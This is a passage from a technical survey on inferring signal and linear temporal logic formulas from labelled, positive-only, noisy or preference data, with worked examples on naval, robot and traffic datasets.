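For the signal that peaks at 0.9, the program tries c = 1 and finds the formula true, so the smallest c that makes it true is at most 1. The formula is false at 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, and true at 0.9375. Each test halves the remaining range, so five tests shrink its width from 2 to 0.0625. The limit c must be high enough for both good signals and too low for the bad one. Five tests per signal show that every c from 0.9375 to 1.375 is valid. The exact range is 0.9 ≤ c < 1.4. If the bad signal had peaked at 0.8, no limit would separate the labels, and the formula's shape would have to change.

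Every limit in that range fits the data equally well. A limit of 0.9 forbids any speed above that of the fastest good run, while 1.39 allows almost every speed the bad run reached. The midpoint, 1.15, leaves a margin of 0.25 on both sides.

Some boundaries can be computed without bisection. The robustness of G_I (v ≤ c) is c minus the highest speed in I, so the boundary is that highest speed. Mell, Bastani and colleagues (2023) extend this idea to several parameters at once in *Synthesizing Trajectory Queries from Examples*. Their system, Quivr, searches video for behaviour such as one car turning in front of another. They report that tuning the parameters of one such query by hand can take up to an hour.

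In one Quivr example, a query must accept a car that speeds up, with speeds (0.5, 0.8), and reject one that slows down, with speeds (0.9, 0.6). The query has the form "speed at least p, then speed at least q". Quivr first sets p = q and computes the largest value at which each car matches, which is 0.5 for the accelerating car and 0.6 for the slowing one. By monotonicity, the query wrongly accepts the slowing car whenever p and q are both at most 0.6, and wrongly rejects the accelerating car whenever both exceed 0.5. This leaves two regions to search, one of which contains the valid values, p ≤ 0.5 and 0.6 < q ≤ 0.8.

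This method of pruning was 5.0 times as fast as the earlier technique across 17 tasks (ten from traffic cameras in Tokyo and Warsaw, six from laboratory mice and one synthetic set of ship tracks). But with d parameters, each step can divide the space into 3^d boxes. *Mining Parametric Temporal Logic Properties in Model Based Design for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2015) treats the task as one optimisation problem, and the running time does not depend directly on the number of parameters.

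### Growing the formula as a decision tree

To learn the structure as well, a program can combine many small parametric formulas. Bombara, Belta and others did this with decision trees in 2016. Each node tests a simple formula, usually F or G applied to one threshold, and the program chooses the threshold and interval. Signals that satisfy the formula go left and the others go right until they reach a label. The finished tree translates into one formula, as Neider and Gavran's trees for traces do.

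Choosing a tree's tests one at a time can give a worse tree than choosing them all together, so Liang, Cardona and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Signal Temporal Logic Decision Trees for Classification*, write the task as a mixed-integer linear program. This is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, and a solver can find a provably best answer. In their encoding, each correctly classified signal flows from a source through the tree to a sink, and the solver maximises the number of signals that reach the sink.

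The constraints stay linear because changing a threshold only shifts the robustness by the same amount. The program can compute the robustness of every signal for every interval in advance, and the solver then picks an interval and a shift. The main burden is the number of intervals, since each node needs a binary variable for each one and a signal with 61 time points has 1,891. Liang and colleagues halve the number of node tests by dropping G, since G (h ≤ c) has the same robustness as F (h ≥ c) with the sign reversed.

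Their main example is the naval surveillance dataset, a standard test for these methods. Its ships start in the open sea, at large x. Normal ships sail straight to the harbour, and abnormal ones visit an island first or turn back. A tree of depth two gives this formula for normal behaviour:

G_[13,59] (y > 23.168) ∧ G_[50,59] (x < 25.483)

The ship must stay clear of the island from time 13 and be in the harbour from time 50. Another dataset has 200 signals, in four classes, from a simulated nuclear process. A tree of depth three classified all of them correctly, but this accuracy was measured on the training data, and one of the tree's seven tests uses only the signal at time 210. The optimisation can also include a penalty for each node, which favours short formulas, but Liang and colleagues set the penalty to zero in their experiments.

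### Learning a formula by gradient descent

Trees become slow as datasets and depths grow. Neural networks scale better because gradient descent can process signals in batches, but gradient descent requires a function that changes smoothly with its parameters. Robustness fits this requirement poorly because a maximum depends on only one value, so all the others receive a gradient of zero. The choice between F and G is also discrete.

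*TLINet* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2024) uses a network whose layers mirror the parts of an STL formula. Its predicate modules learn thresholds. Its temporal modules learn the two endpoints of a time interval and give each moment a weight of 1 inside the interval and 0 outside. To choose between the operators F and G, a temporal module computes κ · max(κr), where r are the robustness values. This equals the maximum (F) when κ = 1 and the minimum (G) when κ = −1, and the network learns the probability that κ is 1. Boolean modules choose between "and" and "or" in the same way, and they also learn a probability for including each subformula. After training, a program extracts the formula from the network.

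The network also needs a smooth substitute for the maximum, and the obvious one can get the answer wrong. Softmax takes a weighted average in which larger values receive larger weights. Li and colleagues give the signal (2, 1.1, 0.9, 0, −1) and the formula F_[1,4] (s > 1). The formula is true, because the signal is 1.1 at moment 1, and its robustness is 0.1. Softmax gives

0.440 · 0.1 + 0.360 · (−0.1) + 0.146 · (−1) + 0.054 · (−2) = −0.246

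which would mean that the signal violates the formula. Their "sparse softmax" first divides all the values by the size of the largest, here 0.1. The gaps between them widen, nearly all the weight falls on the top values, and the result is 0.076. Li and colleagues prove that the sign is always right if two settings of the function are large enough for the length of the signal.

Boolean modules compute the expected value of the maximum robustness over the included subformulas. Suppose two subformulas joined by "or" have robustness 0.3 and −0.1, and the module includes them with probability 0.5 and 0.8. The maximum is 0.3 with probability 0.5, when the first is included, and −0.1 with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, when only the second is. The expected value is 0.15 − 0.04 = 0.11. A penalty on p(1 − p) pushes each inclusion probability p towards 0 or 1, so the trained network corresponds to a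 definite formula. Another penalty, on the number of included subformulas, favors short formulas.

Li and colleagues call their method template-free, but the user still chooses the number of layers, the type of each layer and the number of modules in it, and the language has no "until" operator. A later paper, *From High-Level Communication Requirements to KPIs via Conformal Signal Temporal Logic Learning* (Chen, Giustini and colleagues, 2026), describes the same arrangement of layers as a template. This template allows a far wider range of formulas than G_I (v ≤ c), but a poor choice of layers can still exclude the intended formula.

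### Different formulas for the same ships

*Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists results for several methods on the naval data. The one labeled "graph search" is an older method that searches a graph of parametric formulas.

| Method | Misclassification rate | Time | Learned formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 0.0100 | 1,996 s | F_[28,53] (x < 30.85) ∧ G_[2,26] (y > 21.31) ∧ (x > 11.10) |
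| Decision tree | 0.0195 | 140 s | a long disjunction of several cases |
| Graph search | 0.0885 | 996 s | F_[0,33] (G_[18,23] (y > 19.88) ∧ G_[9,30] (x < 34.08)) |
| TLINet | 1.25 (unit not stated) | 38 s | F_[55,60] (x < 25.89) ∧ G_[0,16] (y > 23.77) |

TLINet ran about 50 times faster than the boosted trees, and its error is close to theirs if its error figure is a percentage. Its formula has size 5, counting each threshold as one node, compared with 7 for the boosted trees and 6 for the graph search.

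The accurate formulas classify some ships differently, though the data may not contain such ships. A ship that stays clear of the island and enters the harbour at time 55 satisfies TLINet's formula but violates the formula from Liang and colleagues' tree, which requires the ship to be in the harbour from time 50. In *Differentiable Inference of Temporal Logic Formulas*, Fronda and Abbas (2022) built the first recurrent neural network for this task and also found that different formulas reach similar error rates. They conclude that labeled signals do not determine the formula.

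### Attaching a coverage guarantee

Conformal prediction gives any classifier, including a learned formula, a statistical guarantee. The classifier outputs a set of labels, and the method controls how often that set omits the true label. This requires calibration signals, which are labeled signals held out from training.

Each pair of a signal and a label receives a nonconformity score, which is higher when the label fits the signal worse. Wang and colleagues use −Yρ, where ρ is the signal's robustness and Y is 1 for the label "good" and −1 for "bad". For n calibration signals and a permitted error rate α, the cutoff is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of their scores. For a new signal, the method returns every label whose score is at most the cutoff.

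Suppose there are nine calibration signals, with scores −0.9, −0.8, −0.7, −0.6, −0.5, −0.4, −0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and α is 0.2. The cutoff is the eighth score, 0.1. A new signal with robustness 0.5 scores −0.5 for "good" and 0.5 for "bad". Only the first is below the cutoff, so the answer is {good}. A signal with robustness 0.05 scores −0.05 for "good" and 0.05 for "bad". Both are below the cutoff, so the answer contains both labels.

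The returned set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α if the calibration signals and the new signal are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order. Signals drawn independently from the same source meet this condition. The probability is an average over signals, so the guarantee does not apply to one particular signal or to the good and bad classes separately.

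The guarantee also does not ensure that the formula is good. It holds even for a formula that is true of every signal, because the program then returns both labels often enough to reach the target. The average size of the label sets is therefore a more useful measure of quality, and it should be close to one.

In *Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) build a smooth version of conformal prediction into TLINet's training, so that the network learns formulas that give small prediction sets. They tested it on simulated robot tasks from the VIMA benchmark, with 2,000 trajectories per task, split 60/20/20 into training, calibration and test sets. In the easier task, a robot arm places a block in a basket without violating a constraint. The misclassification rate on test data fell from 1.25% with ordinary TLINet to 0.5%, or from about five mistakes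 to two on 400 test trajectories. The average set size stayed at one down to α = 0.005. In the harder task, where block A must go into the basket before block B, the misclassification rate fell from 5.38% to 2.18%.

The formula for the harder task is

G_[24,38] (112.10 < x₁ < 146.98 ∧ 63.74 < y₁ < 88.83)

where x₁ and y₁ give the position of block A. It has no condition on block B. Li and colleagues regard this as a simplification that suffices for classification, and on their data it nearly does. As an objective it would be a failure, since a robot could satisfy it by placing block A and stopping.

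### When the data change

A learner is often trained on signals recorded under controlled conditions and then used on different ones. The signals are then no longer exchangeable, so the guarantee no longer holds. Wang and colleagues address the case in which the mix of trajectories changes but the correct label for each trajectory does not. They weight each calibration signal by how much more common such signals are in use than in training, and compute the cutoff from the weighted scores. Exact weights would restore the guarantee, but the program has to estimate them by comparing distances to neighbouring trajectories in the two datasets, so in practice the guarantee is approximate.

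They also retrain the formula on a small sample from the new conditions. On the changed naval data, the retrained formula misclassified 7% of signals, compared with 5% for TLINet trained directly on such data and 2.5% for an ordinary recurrent network, which produces no formula. On the changed block-placing data, the retrained formula misclassified 1.5%, TLINet 1.25% and the recurrent network 8%. Weighted and unweighted conformal prediction gave nearly the same results after retraining, so most of the benefit seems to come from the new formula. The retrained formula for the ships is F_[25,26] (x ≤ 38.6) ∧ G_[11,12] (y ≥ 24.1). It checks a ship's position at four moments in the first half of its voyage and does not require it to reach the harbour.

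### Many classes

With more than two classes, a program can learn one formula per class, with the goal that each signal satisfies its own class's formula and violates all the others. It predicts the class whose pattern the signal's robustness values contradict least. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference with Many Classes* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often signals matched these patterns on CALVIN, a benchmark of robot manipulation tasks, using training, validation, calibration and test splits.

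| Dataset | Classes | Split | Correct class | Satisfies own formula | Matches whole pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval | 3 | 1,200/300/249/251 | 98.0% | 92.4% | 87.2% |
| Synthetic | 7 | 10,500/2,625/2,184/2,191 | 99.6% | 96.6% | 72.2% |
| CALVIN | 12 | 2,165/543/456/456 | 90.1% | 71.7% | 57.9% |

The program can classify a trajectory correctly even if the trajectory doesn't satisfy its class's formula, because the prediction depends only on which class fits least badly. In the CALVIN class for rotating an object, no test trajectory satisfied the formula, yet the program classified 71% of them correctly. An objective based on that formula would require behavior that none of those trajectories showed.

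The overall guarantee can also hold when one class is badly covered, because higher coverage in other classes offsets it. With α = 0.1 and one cutoff for all classes, the set contained the true label for only 79.4% of the signals in one naval class and 46.0% in one synthetic class. Wang and colleagues therefore compute a separate cutoff for each class, so that each class has its own guarantee. Coverage rose to about 92% in all three naval classes. The lowest class coverage rose to 87.2% on the synthetic data, and from 75.0% to 87.0% on CALVIN, where the average set grew from 1.13 to 1.25 labels. Some classes still fell short of 90% because the guarantee averages over possible calibration sets, and CALVIN has only about 38 calibration signals per class.

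### A guarantee about the formulas themselves

Chen and colleagues offer a guarantee about the formulas rather than the labels. Their program runs TLINet up to ten times on the same data and keeps formulas that are simple and differ enough from those already kept. It tunes its rules for when to keep a formula and when to stop on 120 separate calibration tasks, each with its own training and validation data. With 95% confidence, the chance that the final set contains no formula with at least 80% accuracy is then below a limit the user chooses.

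They tested this on simulated network traffic, where a known formula had produced the labels:

G_[0,60] (latency < 100) ∧ G_[56,60] (backlog < 30)

In their example, a single run of TLINet gave a formula with 65% accuracy. The calibrated set held two formulas, with accuracies of 96.9% and 85%. The better one was

G_[20,31] (latency < 137) ∧ G_[25,60] (backlog < 55)

The learned formula has the same shape as the true formula, which produced the labels, but both thresholds are far too lenient, and it checks latency at only 12 of the 61 moments. A connection with a constant latency of 120 and almost no backlog satisfies the learned formula but violates the true one.

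## What can be learned from good examples alone, or when some labels are wrong?

If we remove the two bad traces from the robot's sample, only (∅, ∅, g) and (∅, g, ∅) remain. The formula "true", which every trace satisfies, is then consistent, and no formula is shorter. A formula that only these two traces satisfy is consistent too. A good trace can rule out a formula that is too strict, but never one that is too lenient, so collecting more good traces doesn't solve the problem. E. Mark Gold proved more generally in 1967 that, for classes of models that include LTLf formulas, no learner can always identify the right one from positive examples.

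Often there are only good traces to learn from. Chou, Ozay and Berenson, in *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, point out that demonstrating bad behaviour can require a person to spill a drink or crash into an obstacle. With a medical device or a self-driving car, a bad trace may record an injury. A learner without bad traces needs some other basis for choosing between formulas.

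### The smallest set of accepted traces

Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, look for the strictest formula within a size bound n. Let L(φ) be the set of all traces that satisfy φ. They require that

- φ is true of every good trace and |φ| ≤ n, and
- no other formula φ′ that meets the first condition has L(φ′) ⊊ L(φ).

The bound prevents the learner from returning a formula that only lists the examples. The criterion assumes that the intended formula fits within the bound and that the good traces are varied enough to rule out any stricter formula.

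The formula ¬s U g meets both conditions given only the robot's two good traces, with n = 4 and distinct subformulas counted as Roy and colleagues do. So does ¬g ∧ F g, "start away from the goal and reach it later", but it accepts the bad trace (s, ∅, g). Neither formula is stricter than the other, because ¬s U g rejects that trace but accepts (g, ∅, ∅), which ¬g ∧ F g rejects. The learner returns only one such formula, and the criterion does not favour the one that mentions the spill.

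The search starts from the formula "true". In each round, a solver looks for a formula within the bound that accepts all the good traces and rejects some trace that the current formula accepts. If the new formula accepts no trace that the current one rejects, it replaces the current one. Otherwise, the program finds a trace that only the new formula accepts and adds it to a list of artificial bad traces, which rules the new formula out. The search ends when the solver can find no more candidates.

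Roy and colleagues tested this on 12 common specification patterns, using n = 10 and 10,000 good traces of ten moments for each pattern. Five of the 12 learned formulas were at least as strict as the true one. Each of the other seven accepted some trace that the true formula rejects. Fully comparing formulas would require extremely long traces, so the program considered only traces of up to eight moments and can't guarantee that it finds a strictest formula. On simulated drone flights, the program learned that a change in yaw always comes with a change in roll. That is true of the recorded flights, but they can't show whether it is a requirement or just how the drone happened to fly.

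### The tightest fit to the signals

For real-valued signals, the tool TeLEx, by Jha, Tiwari and colleagues (2019), in *TeLEx*, takes a template and a set of good signals ξ₁, ξ₂, … and chooses the thresholds and time bounds θ. Chou and colleagues write its criterion as

θ* = arg max_θ min_j τ(θ, ξ_j)

where τ measures how tightly a signal fits the formula. Ordinary robustness would not work here. The robustness of G_I (v ≤ c) rises with c, so the best speed limit would be infinite. Tightness favours a formula that the signals satisfy with little to spare. The two good speed signals from the previous section peak at 0.7 and 0.9 metres per second, so the tightest limit is close to 0.9. Tightness is also a smooth function of the parameters, which lets TeLEx use gradient-based optimisation. Jha and colleagues report that this is 30 to 100 times as fast as gradient-free methods.

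TeLEx assumes that the good signals come close to the limits of what is allowed. If a robot never drove faster than 0.9 because it never needed to, TeLEx still treats that speed as a limit.

Several formulas can also fit the same examples tightly. In a test by Chou and colleagues, a demonstrator had to pass through a rectangular region within the first eight time steps on the way to a goal. With the template "eventually be inside a box", TeLEx returned different boxes on different runs, because a small box around almost any part of the path fits tightly. *Logic of Fuzzy Paths* (2026) applied TeLEx to 20 paths around an obstacle in a corridor, ten on each side. One template put a single box around all the paths, but any such box also covers the obstacle between them. Another template split the 24 time steps into two parts with a box for each, and none of the 20 paths satisfied the resulting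 formula.

### Paths the demonstrator did not take

Chou and colleagues get their bad examples from the assumption that people don't waste effort. Let c(ξ) be the cost of a path, such as its length, and let ξ* be the cheapest path that satisfies the true formula. They assume that a demonstration ξ satisfies the formula and that

c(ξ) ≤ (1 + δ) c(ξ*)

where δ says how far from optimal the demonstrator may be. It follows that any possible path cheaper than c(ξ)/(1 + δ) must violate the formula. If it satisfied the formula, ξ* would cost no more than that path, and the demonstration would exceed its limit.

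Suppose a person guides the robot around the spill along a 13-metre path, and the direct path through the spill is 9 metres. With δ = 0.3, every path shorter than 10 metres counts as bad, including the direct one. With δ = 0.7, only paths shorter than about 7.6 metres count as bad, so the learner can no longer infer from the demonstration that the spill matters. If δ is too small, the learner treats acceptable paths as violations.

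The program proposes a smallest formula that fits the evidence so far, then searches for a path that satisfies it at a lower cost than the demonstration. If it finds one, it adds that path as a bad trace and tries again. It also uses the standard conditions for local optimality to learn where the regions in the formula are. For example, a path that bends around a corner is optimal only if something makes the robot avoid that corner. If the path planner always finds a lower-cost path when one exists, and some formula in the language makes every demonstration optimal, the method returns a shortest such formula.

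In one experiment, a robot arm with seven joints had to press a button on a tap, take a cup and bring it to a customer, keeping the cup within certain angles after picking it up. Two human demonstrations in virtual reality, with δ = 0.7, were enough to learn the correct formula. The first formula let the arm press the button and take the cup in either order, and it applied the angle limits too late. The second corrected the angle limits, and the third matched the true task. Each round took about 30 minutes. Both demonstrations passed through a region irrelevant to the task. The learned formula correctly left the region out, because avoiding it would not have improved the paths' objective value.

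The method fails to learn a requirement when meeting it takes no extra effort. In another test, a robot had to visit a mug, then a coffee machine, then a goal. On one floor plan, the shortest path already visited the coffee machine before the goal, so the program did not learn that this order was required. A second floor plan, where the robot had to double back to follow this order, provided the missing evidence.

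### A probability for each formula

Shah, Kamath and colleagues, in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, calculate how probable each formula is, given the set D of demonstrations:

P(φ | D) ∝ P(φ) · P(trace₁ | φ) · P(trace₂ | φ) · …

The prior P(φ) covers formulas that are conjunctions of conditions of the forms "always p", "eventually p" and "a before b". If φ has N conditions, the likelihood of a trace is proportional to 2^N when the trace satisfies them all, and to a small constant ε otherwise. The factor is 2^N because N conditions can be true or false in 2^N combinations, and a trace would rarely satisfy all of them by chance.

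Each good trace that satisfies both F g and F g ∧ G ¬s therefore doubles the odds in favour of the longer formula, so ten such traces multiply the odds by 1,024. Shah and colleagues also tried a likelihood that treats all satisfied formulas alike. It gave more probability to simple, uninformative formulas, which is the same problem that makes "true" consistent with any set of good traces.

This approach assumes that a condition met in every demonstration was probably intended. The main test was setting a dinner table with up to eight pieces while keeping away from a centrepiece. Six people gave 71 demonstrations, and the true order was large plate, small plate, then bowl. Conditions shared by the learned and true formulas made up over 90% of all the conditions in either one.

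However, with all 71 demonstrations and a prior that favoured long sequences, the most probable formula also required the fork before the spoon. Four demonstrations broke this rule. Shah and colleagues had set ε so that one violation would cancel four successes, so the four violations offset only 16 of the 67 demonstrations that followed the rule. With a prior that split the pieces into separate sequences, the true formula was always among the five most probable.

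*Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) presents a later version that also learns from bad traces. If a formula with N conditions correctly rejects a bad trace, the trace's likelihood under that formula is proportional to 2^N/(2^N − 1). This factor is 2 for one condition but only about 1.001 for ten, so bad traces barely distinguish between long formulas that reject them. They mainly help by eliminating formulas that accept them.

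Other work replaces this counting argument with a model of the environment. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues infer specifications from the behavior of an agent acting under uncertainty (*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, 2018). Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia estimate the probability of each specification and reduce the running time from exponential to polynomial in episode length (*Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, 2019).

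In *Probabilistic Specification Learning for Planning with Safety Constraints*, Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues learn a finite automaton instead of a formula. Their program arranges the demonstrations in a tree and merges states to make a small automaton with a probability on each transition. The probability of a trace is the product of its transition probabilities and the probability of stopping in the last state. They treat more probable traces as preferred, which assumes that people more often demonstrate what they prefer.

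They tested it on five demonstrations in which a robot had to reach a charging station, drying off on a carpet first if it had been in water. With cautious merging, the automaton captured both requirements, but it also required the robot to reach the charger exactly one step after leaving the carpet, because every demonstration that used the carpet did so. With aggressive merging, the automaton required only that the robot reach the charger. Watanabe and colleagues then supplied the rules about lava and water by hand and allowed merges only between states that were equivalent under those rules. Even aggressive merging gave a small automaton that obeyed them. The hand-written rules serve the same purpose as an unlimited supply of bad traces, but someone has to know them in advance.

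### When a label is wrong

So far, every label has been correct. An exact learner has to fit every label, including wrong ones. The table shows how flipping one label at a time affects the robot's smallest consistent formula. We count a negated proposition as one node when measuring formula size.

| Flipped label | A smallest consistent formula | Size |
|---|---|---|
| none | ¬s U g | 3 |
| (∅, g, ∅) recorded as bad | ¬s U G g | 4 |
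| (∅, ∅, g) recorded as bad | X g | 2 |
| (s, ∅, g) recorded as good | F g | 2 |
| (∅, ∅, ∅) recorded as good | ¬s | 1 |

In the second row, the wrong label makes the formula longer. The robot now has to eventually reach the goal and stay there, because the learner must reject the trace in which it leaves. The other three errors make the formula shorter, so length alone doesn't reveal a mistake. In a larger sample, a wrong label tends to contradict a pattern that many other traces support, and the formula has to grow to fit the exception.

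The usual remedy is to allow some mistakes, as most learners for signals do. For a sample T, the misclassification rate, also called the loss, is

ℓ(T, φ) = (good traces where φ is false + bad traces where φ is true) / |T|

and the learner looks for the smallest formula with ℓ(T, φ) ≤ κ, where the user chooses the tolerance κ.

On four traces this doesn't help. With the label of (∅, g, ∅) flipped and κ = 0.25, the learner can return g, "start at the goal". This formula is false on all four traces, so its only mistake is the one trace still labeled good. Suppose instead that each of the four traces appears ten times and only one copy of (∅, g, ∅) has the wrong label. The formula ¬s U g then makes one mistake in 40, a loss of 0.025. Every formula of size 1 or 2 makes at least 11 mistakes, a loss of at least 0.275. Any tolerance of at least 0.025 but below 0.275 therefore recovers ¬s U g. At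 0.275 the learner returns ¬s, which doesn't mention the goal. To choose the tolerance, the user needs a rough idea of how many labels are wrong, which the labels don't provide.

Gaglione and others extended the SAT encoding to this problem using MaxSAT, in which the solver may break optional constraints but minimizes the total weight of those it breaks. The constraints that describe the formula and its truth values remain compulsory. Each label becomes an optional constraint with weight 1/|T|, so the total weight of the broken constraints equals the loss.

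### When the trace itself is wrong

A sensor fault can change what a trace records even if its label is right. In *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026) replace each recorded trace with a group of traces that might have happened, made up of every trace that differs from the recording in at most k truth values. For (∅, ∅, g) and k = 1, the group has seven traces: the recording itself and one for each of the six truth values that could be wrong.

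The learned formula only has to classify one trace in each group correctly. For each possible trace t, the program has a variable z_t that is 1 if it selects t, and a selected trace must agree with the formula. The solver minimises

(1/|T|) · Σ over groups of Π over t in the group of (1 − z_t)

The product is 1 when the program selects no trace from a group and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the groups that the formula cannot fit. Because the objective multiplies variables, this is a pseudo-Boolean optimisation problem rather than ordinary MaxSAT.

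Allowing an error anywhere in a trace lets uninformative formulas fit the data. When k = 1, the single proposition g fits every group, because changing g at moment 0 is enough to make it true or false. Fahim and colleagues let the user list propositions that the formula must contain, which prevents some of these answers. In two of their tests, the program still left out the temporal operator, returning x₀ instead of F x₀ and ¬x₀ instead of G ¬x₀.

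Their other tests used a heating and cooling system whose true rule was G((hot ∧ Occ) → X AC), meaning that whenever the room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning must be on at the next moment. They altered one proposition within part of each trace and set κ = 0.25. In three of four tests, the new method learned G(AC → Occ), "the air conditioning is on only when the room is occupied". The MaxSAT learner returned X hot, ¬hot U X hot and, twice, F AC ∧ ¬AC, none of which connects the air conditioning to the heat or the occupants. However, the MaxSAT learner took at most 8.2 seconds, while the new method took between 6.5 and 73.1.

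Fahim and colleagues conclude that the formulas their program learned are closer to the true ones than those of the earlier method, but none of the ten is equivalent to its true formula. One of them, G(AC → Occ), reverses the direction of the rule, so a controller that never turns on the air conditioning satisfies it, however hot and crowded the room becomes.

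## How can comparisons choose between candidate formulas?

The robot's four labels are consistent with both ¬s U g and F g ∧ G ¬s. The two formulas disagree on (∅, g, s), in which the robot reaches the goal and then drives into the spill. A designer could choose between them by labeling that run. However, *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries* (Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte et al., 2023) cites studies in which people made more mistakes when labeling single behaviours than when saying which of two was better. A comparison is easier to answer but usually gives less information than a label. Using it as evidence also requires an assumption about how a person's preferences relate to the formula.

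### When a comparison rules out a formula

Shah and colleagues assume that a person never prefers a behaviour that violates the intended formula to one that satisfies it. A strict preference then rules out only the candidate formulas that the preferred behaviour violates and the other satisfies. If the person calls the two behaviours equally good, a candidate must be satisfied by both behaviours or by neither.

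The table applies this rule to the robot's two candidates.

| Answer | ¬s U g | F g ∧ G ¬s |
|---|---|---|
| (∅, ∅, g) is better than (∅, g, s) | possible | possible |
| (∅, ∅, ∅) is better than (∅, g, s) | impossible | possible |
| (∅, ∅, g) and (∅, g, s) are equally good | possible | impossible |

Someone who dislikes the spill would naturally give the first answer, but it rules out neither formula. Both runs satisfy ¬s U g, so that formula is consistent with either preference. The second answer is more useful because it ranks the run through the spill below a run that fails outright.

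When a person compares a behaviour that satisfies only the first candidate with one that satisfies only the second, any answer except "I can't compare them" rules out at least one candidate. No such pair exists for the robot's candidates, because every trace that satisfies F g ∧ G ¬s also satisfies ¬s U g.

### Scoring formulas by robustness

Robustness usually orders two behaviours even when both satisfy the formula. The standard way to use this is a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, with robustness as the measure of quality. The probability that a person prefers behaviour a to behaviour b is

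P(a over b) = σ(β(ρ(a) − ρ(b))), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The number β sets how reliable we take the person to be. At β = 0 every answer is a coin flip. At β = 1 a robustness advantage of 0.7 gives a 67% chance that the person prefers the better behaviour, and at β = 5 the chance is 97%. The score of a formula φ adds up the logarithms of these probabilities over all the comparisons:

score(φ) = Σ log σ(β(ρ(preferred) − ρ(other))) − λ|φ|

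The last term is an optional penalty on the formula's size |φ|. The score is never positive, and a higher score means the formula makes the person's answers more probable.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A person ranks three robot runs first, second and third, which gives three comparisons. Formula A is G_I (y ≥ 0.2), "stay at least 0.2 metres from the spill", and its robustness on the runs is 1.0, 0.3 and 0.1 metres. Formula B requires the robot to arrive before a deadline, and its robustness is the number of seconds to spare: 0.5, 2 and 3. All three runs satisfy both formulas. With β = 1 and no size penalty, the scores are

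- A: log σ(0.7) + log σ(0.9) + log σ(0.2) = −0.40 − 0.34 − 0.60 = −1.34
- B: log σ(−1.5) + log σ(−2.5) + log σ(−1) = −1.70 − 2.58 − 1.31 = −5.59

If we replace robustness with 1 for true and 0 for false, every difference is zero and both formulas score 3 · log 0.5 = −2.08. Robustness, by contrast, favours A, which orders the runs as the person did, over B, which reverses the order. The score overstates the evidence somewhat because it treats the three comparisons as independent, although they come from a single ranking.

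The score does not depend on A's threshold. If we raise the threshold from 0.2 metres to 1 metre, all three robustness values fall by 0.8, so their differences and the score stay the same, even though only the first run now satisfies the formula. For a formula with one threshold, comparisons scored this way can show which quantity matters but not where to set its threshold. In a conjunction, thresholds can change the score because they affect which part has the lowest robustness.

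The size penalty is equivalent to a prior probability proportional to e^(−λ|φ|), so longer formulas start out less probable. A formula that gives every behaviour the same robustness has a loss of 0.69 per comparison, and the loss cannot go below zero. Three comparisons can therefore raise another formula's score by at most 2.08 above this one's. With λ = 0.5, this can justify at most four extra nodes.

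"Preference" can mean a preference among formulas, such as the size penalty, or a person's preference among behaviours. *Adaptive Teaching of Temporal Logic Formulas to Preference-based Learners* (Xu, Chen and Topcu, 2021) uses the first meaning. Its learner favours some formulas over others, for example those with the same temporal operator as its current guess. A teacher who knows the target formula picks labeled demonstrations that lead the learner to it, without anyone comparing behaviours.

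### The unit problem

If we measure A in centimetres, its robustness values become 100, 30 and 10. The formula is still true of the same runs and ranks them in the same order. Karagulle and colleagues prove that scaling all robustness values by the same positive number never changes a ranking. But the score depends on the size of the differences as well as their sign, so it rises from −1.34 to about −0.000000002, as if the evidence for A had become overwhelming.

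This can change which formula wins. Suppose formula C is a speed limit, with margins of 2.0, 0.1 and 0.2 kilometres per hour on the three runs. C ranks the second and third runs in the wrong order but gives the first run a much larger margin than the other two.

| Formula | Robustness on the three runs | Score | Score after dividing by the largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, in metres | 1.0, 0.3, 0.1 | −1.34 | −1.34 |
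| A, in centimetres | 100, 30, 10 | −0.000000002 | −1.34 |
| B, in seconds | 0.5, 2, 3 | −5.59 | −3.04 |
| C, in kilometres per hour | 2.0, 0.1, 0.2 | −1.04 | −1.39 |

C beats A when A uses metres but loses when A uses centimetres, because β has units too. Using β = 1 for every formula assumes that a metre of clearance, a second to spare and a kilometre per hour affect the person's choices equally. Nobody has checked this assumption.

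The problem also arises inside a single formula that combines different quantities. *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (2026) explains that each threshold's robustness carries the units of the quantity it measures, so the maximum in an "or" compares numbers that have no common meaning. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) gives an example from car testing:

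G_[0,10] (speed < 50) ∨ F_[0,30] (rpm > 2700)

The car's speed ranges from 0 to 120 and its engine speed from 0 to 4,800 revolutions per minute. If the car's speed never exceeds 5 and its engine speed never exceeds 1,000, the two margins are 45 and −1,700, and the robustness is 45. On a scale of thousands, 45 looks like a near violation, although the car is far below its speed limit. Engineers who search for inputs that make a system violate its specification call this the scale problem, and *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification* (2019) describes it as widely recognised.

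### Ways to normalise

*Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* recommends dividing signals and thresholds by known operating bounds. In the car example, the largest possible speed margin is 50, so a margin of 45 becomes 0.9. The score then no longer depends on the unit, but it does depend on the bounds, because doubling the assumed maximum halves every difference in robustness. Someone has to choose the bounds, like the template, before seeing any comparisons.

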